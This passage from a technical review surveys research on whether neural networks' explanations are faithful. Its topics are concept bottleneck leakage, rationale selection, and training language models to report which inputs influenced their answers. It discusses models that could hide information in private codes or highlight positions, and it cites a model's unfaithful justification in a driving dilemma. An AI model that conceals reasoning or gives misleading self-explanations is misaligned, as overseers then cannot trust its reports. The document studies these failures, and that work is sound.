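They did the same for the explanation loss and calculated the correlation between the two sets of effects. Across ten datasets, the correlation averaged 0.49 in a network with 144 attention heads and 0.90 in one with 384. The larger network had learned its explanations from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the classifier's own gradients, which may have raised the correlation.

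However, the correlations were about the same, at 0.54 and 0.90, in networks trained only to classify. These networks had not learned to explain anything, so a high correlation doesn't show that a network has learned to explain itself faithfully. Measuring the overlap with an unrelated second task would show how much of the overlap comes from using the same network.

The overlap was also smallest near the output. In the smaller network it was 0.90 to 0.98 in the first six layers but 0.43 in the last. An auxiliary head on a late decoder state would read from this part of the network, where the two computations overlap less. Yoshikawa and colleagues call the evidence descriptive.

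### Predicting explanations can change what a model uses

Training a model to produce explanations alongside its outputs can sometimes make the outputs depend on the features that the explanations name. In an experiment from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, simulated agents earned a reward for picking the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

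Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Other agents were also trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. They chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the reward had never favoured it and the predictions did not feed into their choices. This is better evidence than shared attention heads, because the test separated the features from one another and observed which one the agents chose by. Each condition had only three training runs.

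The effect may depend on the features predicting the reward equally well. In the "Sir" translator, "Sir" predicts the pronoun perfectly, while the tag predicts it only 95% of the time, so the output loss would counteract any push towards using the tag.

What the agents predicted also mattered. In a two-dimensional version of a related task, agents that predicted explanations succeeded over 90% of the time, even without a second head that reconstructed the visual input. Agents with only the reconstruction head did worse, although the full input contains more information than the explanation. An auxiliary head that predicts the one feature a task should depend on may therefore influence the model more than one that reconstructs the whole input.

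### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, the predicted features are concepts that people named in advance. Koh and colleagues built one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. It first predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then computes the grade from them. Another of their models identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

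They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns to predict the output from the true concepts, although it receives predicted concepts when the model is used. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, with the same kind of weighted loss used to train an auxiliary head.

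They also trained an ordinary network and a parallel model that predicts the concepts beside the output. The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, which give the typical size of a mistake in grades:

| Model | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
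| Parallel model | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. On birds, every bottleneck did worse than the ordinary network, and the parallel model did best.

A radiologist can correct a predicted concept and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the models considerably more accurate. They stress that a correction shows how the model's output depends on the predicted concept, not what causes the disease. A model can use swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause it.

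The bird labels show how a concept's name can mislead. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having them. A network could learn to recognise the crow first and infer "black wings" from the species, yet its explanation would present the black wings as the reason for predicting a crow.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found some support for this concern in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* When they used gradient methods to map which parts of a photograph affected the wing-pattern prediction, the maps covered the whole bird. They acknowledge that such maps may not suit these models.

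### Information that leaks through a concept

A predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry more information than its name suggests. This is called leakage. Suppose the "Sir" translator has to choose its pronoun from one number, its predicted probability of "polite":

| Tag | Contains "Sir" | Sentences | Predicted probability | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite | yes | 475 | 0.9 | Sie |
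| polite | no | 25 | 0.6 | du |
| informal | yes | 25 | 0.4 | Sie |
| informal | no | 475 | 0.1 | du |

If we read values above 0.5 as "polite", the predicted tag is always correct. The pronoun is also always correct if f is a small network that has learned what each of the four values means. The number labelled "polite" therefore also carries hidden information about "Sir".

Interventions can miss this. To edit a concept in a bottleneck model, researchers often set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values. In this example those are 0.1 and 0.9, so every edit to "polite" gives "Sie" and every edit to "informal" gives "du". The pronoun seems to depend only on the tag because the edit also overwrites the information about "Sir". Comparing the unedited predictions with the pronouns would reveal the 50 sentences in which they disagree.

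Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in the x-ray models. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model that received that concept's true value. The table shows the errors for two of the concepts:

| Model | Only concept 8 | Only concept 10 | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
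| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than is possible from that one concept's true value. Its predicted value for the concept must therefore have carried other information as well. Models trained independently or sequentially showed little sign of this.

But sequential training doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a network learned to predict concepts that were arbitrary divisions of the data with no meaning to people, and a second network then learned the real task from those predictions. With enough of these random concepts, the predictions carried most of the information in the input. Using the exact predicted values always worked better than rounding them to 0 or 1, but even the rounded values became more informative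 as the number of concepts grew, because the pattern across many concepts can encode more about the input than a single concept can.

Concepts proposed by a language model carry a similar risk. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists some that earlier systems used to identify birds from photographs, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". A photograph can't show a bird's voice, so a model that predicts it correctly must be using something else, perhaps the species. The concept labels can also be wrong. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that some methods take them from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and that CLIP may not reflect which concepts are present in a particular image.

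### Measuring and reducing leakage

Recent work measures leakage with mutual information, written I. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's prediction of it and Y the correct output, then

task leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

In the example, the true tag gives 0.71 bits of information about the pronoun and the predicted probability gives 1 bit, so 0.29 bits leak. A similar measure compares the information two predicted concepts give about each other with the information their true values give about each other.

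*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated task leakage for four kinds of model. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and about twice as high for two models that use richer representations of each concept. It was 0.002 for an energy-based model, but that model predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the output doesn't pass through the concepts.

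Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the "Sir" translator, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that binary concepts still leak information, though less.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) propose another remedy in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that the usual concept loss requires each component z of the hidden state to contain its concept but never forbids it to contain more. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input. Their extra loss pulls the component towards a fixed value for each answer:

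penalty = γ × (z − 3)² if the concept is present, and γ × (z + 3)² if it is absent

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also adds random noise to z, which makes small differences harder to use as a code. If the penalty pulled all polite sentences to the same value, the translator could no longer use z to identify which ones contained "Sir". Tutek and Šnajder's tying loss worked in a similar way.

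Preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the named concepts are not enough for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model that also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to the output layer identified 73.3%.

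Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is harmless if a model still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. To encourage this, the hybrid was trained with an extra loss, given a weight of 5, that penalized it for predicting the wrong species after the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. Correcting concepts then improved the hybrid's accuracy, and the hybrid used the concepts much as the independent model did. On average, 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same in both models. The average was 4.45 between two training runs of the independent model, but only 2.01 between the independent model and a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

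This is a good case for the hybrid as a tool that experts can correct, but a weaker one for the 22 concepts as an explanation. The gap in accuracy means that the hybrid was right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, probably in large part because of the unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But that seems to confuse explaining the species with explaining the prediction. Even if the 22 concepts don't determine the species, they do determine the prediction of a model that uses nothing else.

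### Selecting the words before predicting

For text, the bottleneck can be a selection of words from the input. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, FRESH. One model reads the whole text and scores the importance of each word, for example by its attention weights. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or continuous passage. A separate classifier then learns the task from these snippets alone. The scores don't need to explain the first model faithfully, because the explanation concerns only the classifier.

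The table compares the F1 of a classifier that reads the full text with the best version of FRESH:

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

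The loss was largest for single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why the extractor chose a snippet or how the classifier used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) base their criticism in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* on these two gaps. In one of their cases, the selector predicts the answer from the full text and encodes it in the position of the highlight, for example by highlighting words near the beginning for a positive review and near the end for a negative one. The predictor then decodes the position and ignores the words. The explanation counts as faithful by the usual standard because the highlighted text was the predictor's only input, but the highlighted words don't show the reader how the model reached its answer.

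To see whether this could happen, they tried to predict models' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For news topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, they reached 35.4% with FRESH and 41.4% with an older method that trains the selector and predictor together. For film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the figures were 54.2% and 69.1%. The difference may arise because joint training gives the two parts more opportunity to develop a code.

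Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. The positions may reflect where different kinds of text put their important words. Closing the gaps between selected words would hide some of this information, but other signals would remain. Together, a highlight's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted the decisions slightly better than the same measures taken from the full text.

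A selector can mislead without using a code. Consider the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed" because that word will lead the predictor to the same answer. A reader would see a sensible reason and miss the prejudice. One proposed alternative is for the predictor to decide first from the full text and for the selector to then highlight evidence for that decision. This keeps the original model's accuracy, but the decision no longer has to pass through the highlight.

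### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For classification, ChatGPT proposed a few hundred concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, and the classifier computed its answer from their values. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. On film reviews, it scored 94.1%, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary network.

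Leakage may explain part of this. Sun and colleagues cleaned the concept labels used in training by setting a concept to zero whenever it belonged to a different class from the text's correct answer. A positive review that complains about the price therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". Because the cleaned labels depend on the correct answer, the network can predict them better by predicting the class first. Without this step, accuracy on film reviews was only 90.1%.

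Switching off a concept gave more direct evidence. Without "overpriced", the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive on 2,726 restaurant reviews, and another language model judged that 79% of them did describe something overpriced. The concept clearly affected the classifier's answers, mostly on reviews where it applied. Sun and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" test in which people rated the explanations, but these ratings measure plausibility.

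Generating text was harder because, as Sun and colleagues found, no list of concepts could capture everything a language model needs to choose the next word. They therefore added a layer of unlabelled numbers beside the concepts, as in the hybrid bird model, and used both to choose the word. The model could then rely only on the unlabelled layer, so they trained a linear classifier to detect the concepts in that layer while training the layer to make the classifier fail.

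They tested the result on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by setting one concept to 100 and the others to zero. A separate classifier then checked whether the generated text matched the chosen concept:

| Text | Matches with the extra training | Matches without it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% |
| Restaurant reviews | 95% | 69% |
| News topics | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 76% | 21% |

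Both versions of the model recognised the concepts in their input with about 94% to 99% accuracy. The version without the extra training is therefore another example where information is easy to read but has little influence on the output.

Fluency, measured by the original Llama 3's perplexity on the generated text, worsened from 6.6 to 13.0 for restaurant reviews but improved from 41.5 to 37.6 for encyclopedia topics. The steering results don't show how much the concepts matter in normal use, since the value used, 100, may be far above their usual values. The linear classifier could also have missed concepts that the unlabelled layer stored nonlinearly.

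Even if all of this worked perfectly, the explanations would be coarse. For news, the model had only four concepts, one for each topic. A "sport" concept can help explain why an article is about sport, but not why the model wrote "defeated" instead of "beat".

### Why free-form text resists a bottleneck

A written explanation might seem to solve the problem of the limited list, because it can mention anything. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested such a pipeline. One T5 model read the question and wrote an explanation, and a second model chose the answer from the explanation and the list of options, without seeing the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

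| Method | Sentence pairs | Three options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.0 | 69.2 | 61.8 |
| Answer, then explanation | 90.8 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
| Explanation, then answer from it alone | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |

The pipeline lost about 16 points on both sets of commonsense questions. The first model has to explain an answer before one has been chosen, so it must implicitly work one out, but it was trained without any indication of which answer was correct.

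Better explanations would not fully solve this. With explanations written by people, the second model scored 84.8% and 68.6% on the commonsense questions, while a model that also saw the question scored 90.4% and 80.8%. People write explanations to accompany a question, so one like "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is hard to use without it.

Free text also leaves plenty of room for leakage. A pipeline trained end to end could develop a private code, as the natural-language autoencoders did.

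Translation adds two further difficulties. A bottleneck that contains only "polite" is not enough to produce "Machen Sie Witze?", because the model also needs the information that someone is asking about joking. A bottleneck with everything needed to produce the German would contain most of the English sentence, so the explanation would not pick out particular features of the input.

The other difficulty is the target prefix. If the final step receives only the predicted features, it can't make the German grammatical. If it also receives the prefix, "Machen" alone may be enough to produce "Sie", and the prediction "polite" doesn't have to affect the choice.

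A bottleneck is more practical for particular decisions within a text. In Wiseman and colleagues' basketball summaries, the model that chose a record and then copied its value had a small bottleneck at each copied number. This bottleneck doesn't explain why the model chose that record or the words around the number.

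## Training models to report which inputs mattered

A model can learn to report which parts of its input mattered, meaning which ones changed its output when removed or edited, whereas an auxiliary head learns what the input contained. In the example of the invented translator that stores the formality tag but chooses its pronoun from the word "Sir", the head's label for a polite sentence is "polite". The new labels would say that removing "Sir" changes the pronoun and removing the tag does not, so a model that learned them would name the right cause.

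These labels come from intervening on a particular model, so two models may need different labels for the same sentence. Researchers have recently trained language models on such labels to write their explanations as text, but the labels could also be used to train a small head.

### From a removed word to a label

Suppose a model reads "I hate waking up early" and classifies it as negative. A developer can turn this into a training example in four steps:

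1. Run the model and record its answer and the probability of that answer.
2. Replace one word with the placeholder "REDACTED" and run the model again.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original answer has fallen.
4. Repeat this for every word, and use the word with the largest fall as the label.

If ŷ is the original answer and x the sentence, the influence of a word w is

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w replaced)

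With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Word replaced | Probability of "negative" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| "I" | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "hate" | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "waking" | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "up" | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| "early" | 0.85 | 0.10 |

In training, the model receives the sentence, its own answer and a request for the most important word, and learns to output the label, "hate". A head trained to rebuild the sentence would also have to recover "up".

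Making the label for a sentence of m words takes m + 1 runs of the model. Once trained, the model can predict this label in a single reply.

### One-word explanations

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applied this recipe to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned Llama 2. The models classified the sentiment of social media posts, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news headlines.

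They trained separate models to explain their answers in three styles. One style names the most important word, another repeats the sentence with that word blanked out, and the third changes a word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early". They trained each model on about 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training to limit forgetting.

An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. For the larger model, the shares of faithful explanations before and after training were:

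| Style | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, mostly made little difference or lowered these scores.

The scores look low partly because the labels often fail the test. On sentiment, removing the word in the label changed the larger model's answer only 30.4% of the time, since many posts contain several words that express the same sentiment. An explanation can therefore name the most influential word correctly and still count as unfaithful.

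Training also changed the models' answers. After the larger model learned to list words, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics. These drops are large, although Doi and colleagues say they saw no significant drop. A model that has become unstable may change its answer when any word is removed, which would raise the score even if its explanations were no better. Removing random words before and after training would test for this. The sentiment result is easier to trust because accuracy there rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

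Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. Training the larger model only on single words raised its score on the sentiment task from 23.4% to 43.5% when it could list any number of words. Learning to list words for sentiment also raised its scores by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks, but on sentiment, a model trained in one style often improved in the others.

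### Knowing which words usually matter

A model could learn to name "hate" as an important input without using any information about its own computation, because "hate" usually matters when judging sentiment. Doi and colleagues counted the words in faithful explanations to check whether the model was repeating a fixed list. In these explanations, a model trained on sentiment mostly listed words such as "not", "hate" and "love", but on news it listed "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". The model therefore wasn't repeating a fixed list, but a person who had never seen it might have chosen the same words.

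A better control is to train a different model to give the same explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two language models of similar size. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "The answer is B". The model trained as the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers adjusted the wording of the hints so that each model changed its answer in roughly half the cases.

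The explainer was a trained copy of either the same model or the other one:

| Model explained | Explainer | Whole explanation correct | Predicting whether the answer changes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8% | 74.2 |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7% | 71.3 |

Before this training, Qwen got 8.9% of the explanations right and predicted a change only 8.6% of the time.

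Li and colleagues found that models explain themselves better than other models explain them. They interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own computation that another model lacks. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama beat Qwen by only 2.9 points at predicting whether the hint mattered to Llama, so most of what Llama learned was also available to another model.

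The copy can also get the new answer easily by answering the question itself while ignoring the hint. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about an earlier experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. They accept that such simulation is privileged access, but not that it shows a model monitoring its internal states. An accurate simulation may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

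In another experiment, Li and colleagues obtained labels by editing hidden states. They copied part of the state for "Rome is the capital of" into the run on "Paris is the capital of" and trained an explainer to predict the effect. Qwen's predictions about itself were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But a version of Qwen that wasn't given the copied state reached 59.9%, so the text and the position of the edit were enough for most of the correct predictions.

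Labels that come directly from a model's hidden states can also be predictable from the input alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama received sentences labelled according to its own hidden states and had to label new ones. For one set of labels, a simple classifier using only the initial word vectors did at least as well as Llama. For another set, they replaced the labels with ones based on a direction in the hidden states unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

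Those models learned from examples in the prompt rather than from further training, so the result doesn't overturn the findings on hints. It shows why an explainer needs to be compared with a predictor that sees only the input. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports more favourable results from a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference. Frontier models had privileged access, but success on one task did not readily carry over to another.

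Giving a model arbitrary reasons for its decisions also rules out guesses from general knowledge. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to make decisions by giving particular weights to different attributes, and found that they could report the weights accurately. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights were random, so a model could not infer them from what people usually prefer. Training the models to report their weights improved the reports further, including for decisions they had not been fine-tuned to make. The models might still have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it.

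### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

A model may be able to detect that a word changed its answer and still leave the word out of its explanation. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately to detect such words and to mention them in explanations. They inserted a random word or a hint about someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions about social situations and pairs of sentences. In one example, inserting "secretly" into a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report changes the apparent motive from helpfulness to taking credit.

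To train detection, they taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed the answer. To train disclosure, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out explanations and learns from rewards. An explanation earned

reward = 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so always mentioning the insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

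With random words, detection training raised the phi correlation between predicted and actual influence from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama, and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But the trained models still often failed to mention the word when asked to explain their answers. Reinforcement learning brought the correlation between a word's influence and whether the models mentioned it to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

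The paper reports the same opinion scores for both kinds of training (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), so the random-word results are a safer basis for comparing the two kinds of training. The highest score on tasks left out of training was 0.691. Transfer between kinds of insertion was much weaker. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

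These scores also depend on the balanced data, since influential edits can be much rarer in practice. A correlation of 0.536 corresponds to an error rate of about 23% if the model errs equally often on insertions that changed its answer and insertions that didn't. At that rate, if 5% of insertions changed its answer, only about 15% of the insertions it mentioned would have done so.

Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had found a trick for earning the reward. The explanations did not copy more of the question when they correctly mentioned an influential insertion. They became shorter, especially when they left the insertion out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they may also leave out useful context. The reward covers only the inserted word or phrase, so an explanation can earn it and still be wrong about the rest of the question.

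### Whether an explanation helps an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses an observer test, which checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's decisions on related inputs. The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, without training them to explain themselves. The models made yes-or-no decisions about records in seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Another language model, acting as the observer, saw a decision and tried to predict the first model's decision on a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it.

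The related inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, so they avoided the odd sentences that random insertions can produce. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Averaged over five observers, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

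About 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and hit four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

To see whether self-knowledge contributed, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

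| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped more than the substitutes in every family, but the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible justification of the answer, which another capable model could also write. Without this comparison, the headline gains could suggest that models know a good deal about their own decisions.

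In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turned the observer test into a training method. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and training favoured reasoning that let an observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. Some questions contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the reasoning misled the observer, the model rewrote the reasoning to state whether the cue had influenced its answer.

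Training improved the observer's score at detecting the influence of cues by 35 points, but accuracy on a wider range of related questions rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer. The models seem to have mainly learned to report a familiar kind of influence. They could still follow the professor's opinion, because the training rewarded disclosing the influence rather than resisting it.

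### When the labels go out of date

Training a model to explain itself can change how it answers, so labels measured before training may no longer describe it. Li and colleagues avoided this by freezing the model under study and training a separate copy to explain it. However, the copy's explanations describe the original model rather than the copy itself.

Cheah and colleagues calculated their labels once, before training, and did not measure how much training changed the models' decisions. They warn that part of the improvement may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether its final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original ones, so it is hard to tell how serious this problem is.

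Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied the problem directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on old labels and added a penalty for changing its answers:

total loss = explanation loss + λ × KL(original answers, current answers)

KL divergence measures how far the current answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The answers still changed somewhat, so the researchers could check whether the explanations matched the model's old or new behaviour.

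With λ at 1, the explanations matched the new behaviour better. On multiple-choice questions with hints, about 88% of the explanations were correct for the current model and 78.5% for the original model, which had supplied the labels. When the correct explanation differed between the two models, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Without the penalty, its answers drifted much further, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

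To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on labels from the changed model. The copy matched those labels only 78.5% of the time. The changed model therefore had an advantage in explaining its own behaviour, even though it had never been trained on those labels.

They suggest that the model learns to produce its explanation with some of the same computation that produces its answer. To test this, they copied hidden states between questions and measured how the explanation and the answer changed. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 after training with the penalty, 0.53 after training without it, and 0.20 before training. Auxiliary heads usually lack this kind of evidence connecting the explanation to the answer inside the model. However, when they compared the explanation with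 the answer to the question without its hint, the connection appeared only when they copied in one direction.

It is unclear when old labels are good enough. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues controlled how often the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. Explanations tracked the model when at least 70% of labels agreed, but not when 60% or fewer did. Yet labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's original labels on only 53% of examples, still produced explanations that fitted Qwen's own behaviour best, with 69% correct. This may be because random errors do more harm than another model's consistent differences, or because the controlled experiment used a higher learning rate. In a further test, faster training made the answers drift more, but it also widened the margin by which explanations fitted current behaviour better than old behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that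 this is evidence against their hypothesis.

Developers could also deliberately let training change the model's behaviour. Pres (2026), in *Position*, argues for training models to be consistent with their own descriptions of what they do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between a model's stated rule and its responses. If a model says it refuses a type of request but complies with one, training can correct either the rule or the response. This may make the model more predictable, but if the response changes, the explanation does not show why the earlier model complied.

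### Faults in the removal method

Labels can also be wrong because of flaws in the intervention that produced them. Replacing one word at a time misses cases where either of two words is enough for the model's prediction. In "I hate this awful alarm", if either "hate" or "awful" is enough, replacing just one of them may barely change the prediction's probability, and the largest fall might come from replacing "alarm". Training would then teach the model to give a wrong explanation, and a test that used the same method would score that explanation as correct. Replacing pairs of words would help, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs.

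The placeholder "REDACTED" can also affect the answer by making the sentence look strange. A good control is to make the labels with one kind of edit and test the explanations with another. Doi and colleagues' experiments partly do this by testing transfer between edit styles. On sentiment, a model trained on blanked-out words also became better at using ordinary words to reverse its answers. Removing a hint is less disruptive because it leaves a normal question, but the label then covers only the hint.

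Some influences are too rare for a model to learn to predict. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to explain how a description of the user, for example as a sex education teacher, affected whether it refused a request. Removing the description rarely turned a helpful response into a refusal, so the model never learned to predict that change.

### Single answers and generated text

Almost all of these results concern tasks with one short answer. Doi and colleagues used classification, Li and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice letters and single-word completions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used yes-or-no decisions. Cheah and colleagues and Hase and Potts had models write free text, but only to explain or reach a single answer.

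The refusal experiment comes closest to explaining generated text, because Qwen wrote a full response each time. Another language model then classified each response as "refuse" or "comply", so the explanation covered only that choice, not the wording. The explanations also tracked changes in behaviour least well here, matching the new behaviour 63% of the time when it differed from the old.

For translation, the fixed-prefix test could supply the labels. In one run, a Transformer can calculate the probability of every token in an existing translation, given the tokens before it. For a source of 15 words and a translation of 20 tokens, one normal run and 15 runs, each with a different word removed, would give 300 measurements of influence. An auxiliary head could then learn to predict these measurements from the decoder state that produces each token.

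In the basketball summary that gives Russell Westbrook's 50 points twice, a head trained to recover the table would learn to return "50 points" both times. A head trained to report which inputs influenced the output would learn to report the table entry at the first number and leave it out at the second if the model was only repeating its own earlier words. The developer would also need to train a separate predictor on only the table and the text to find out how much of the head's accuracy depends on the decoder state.
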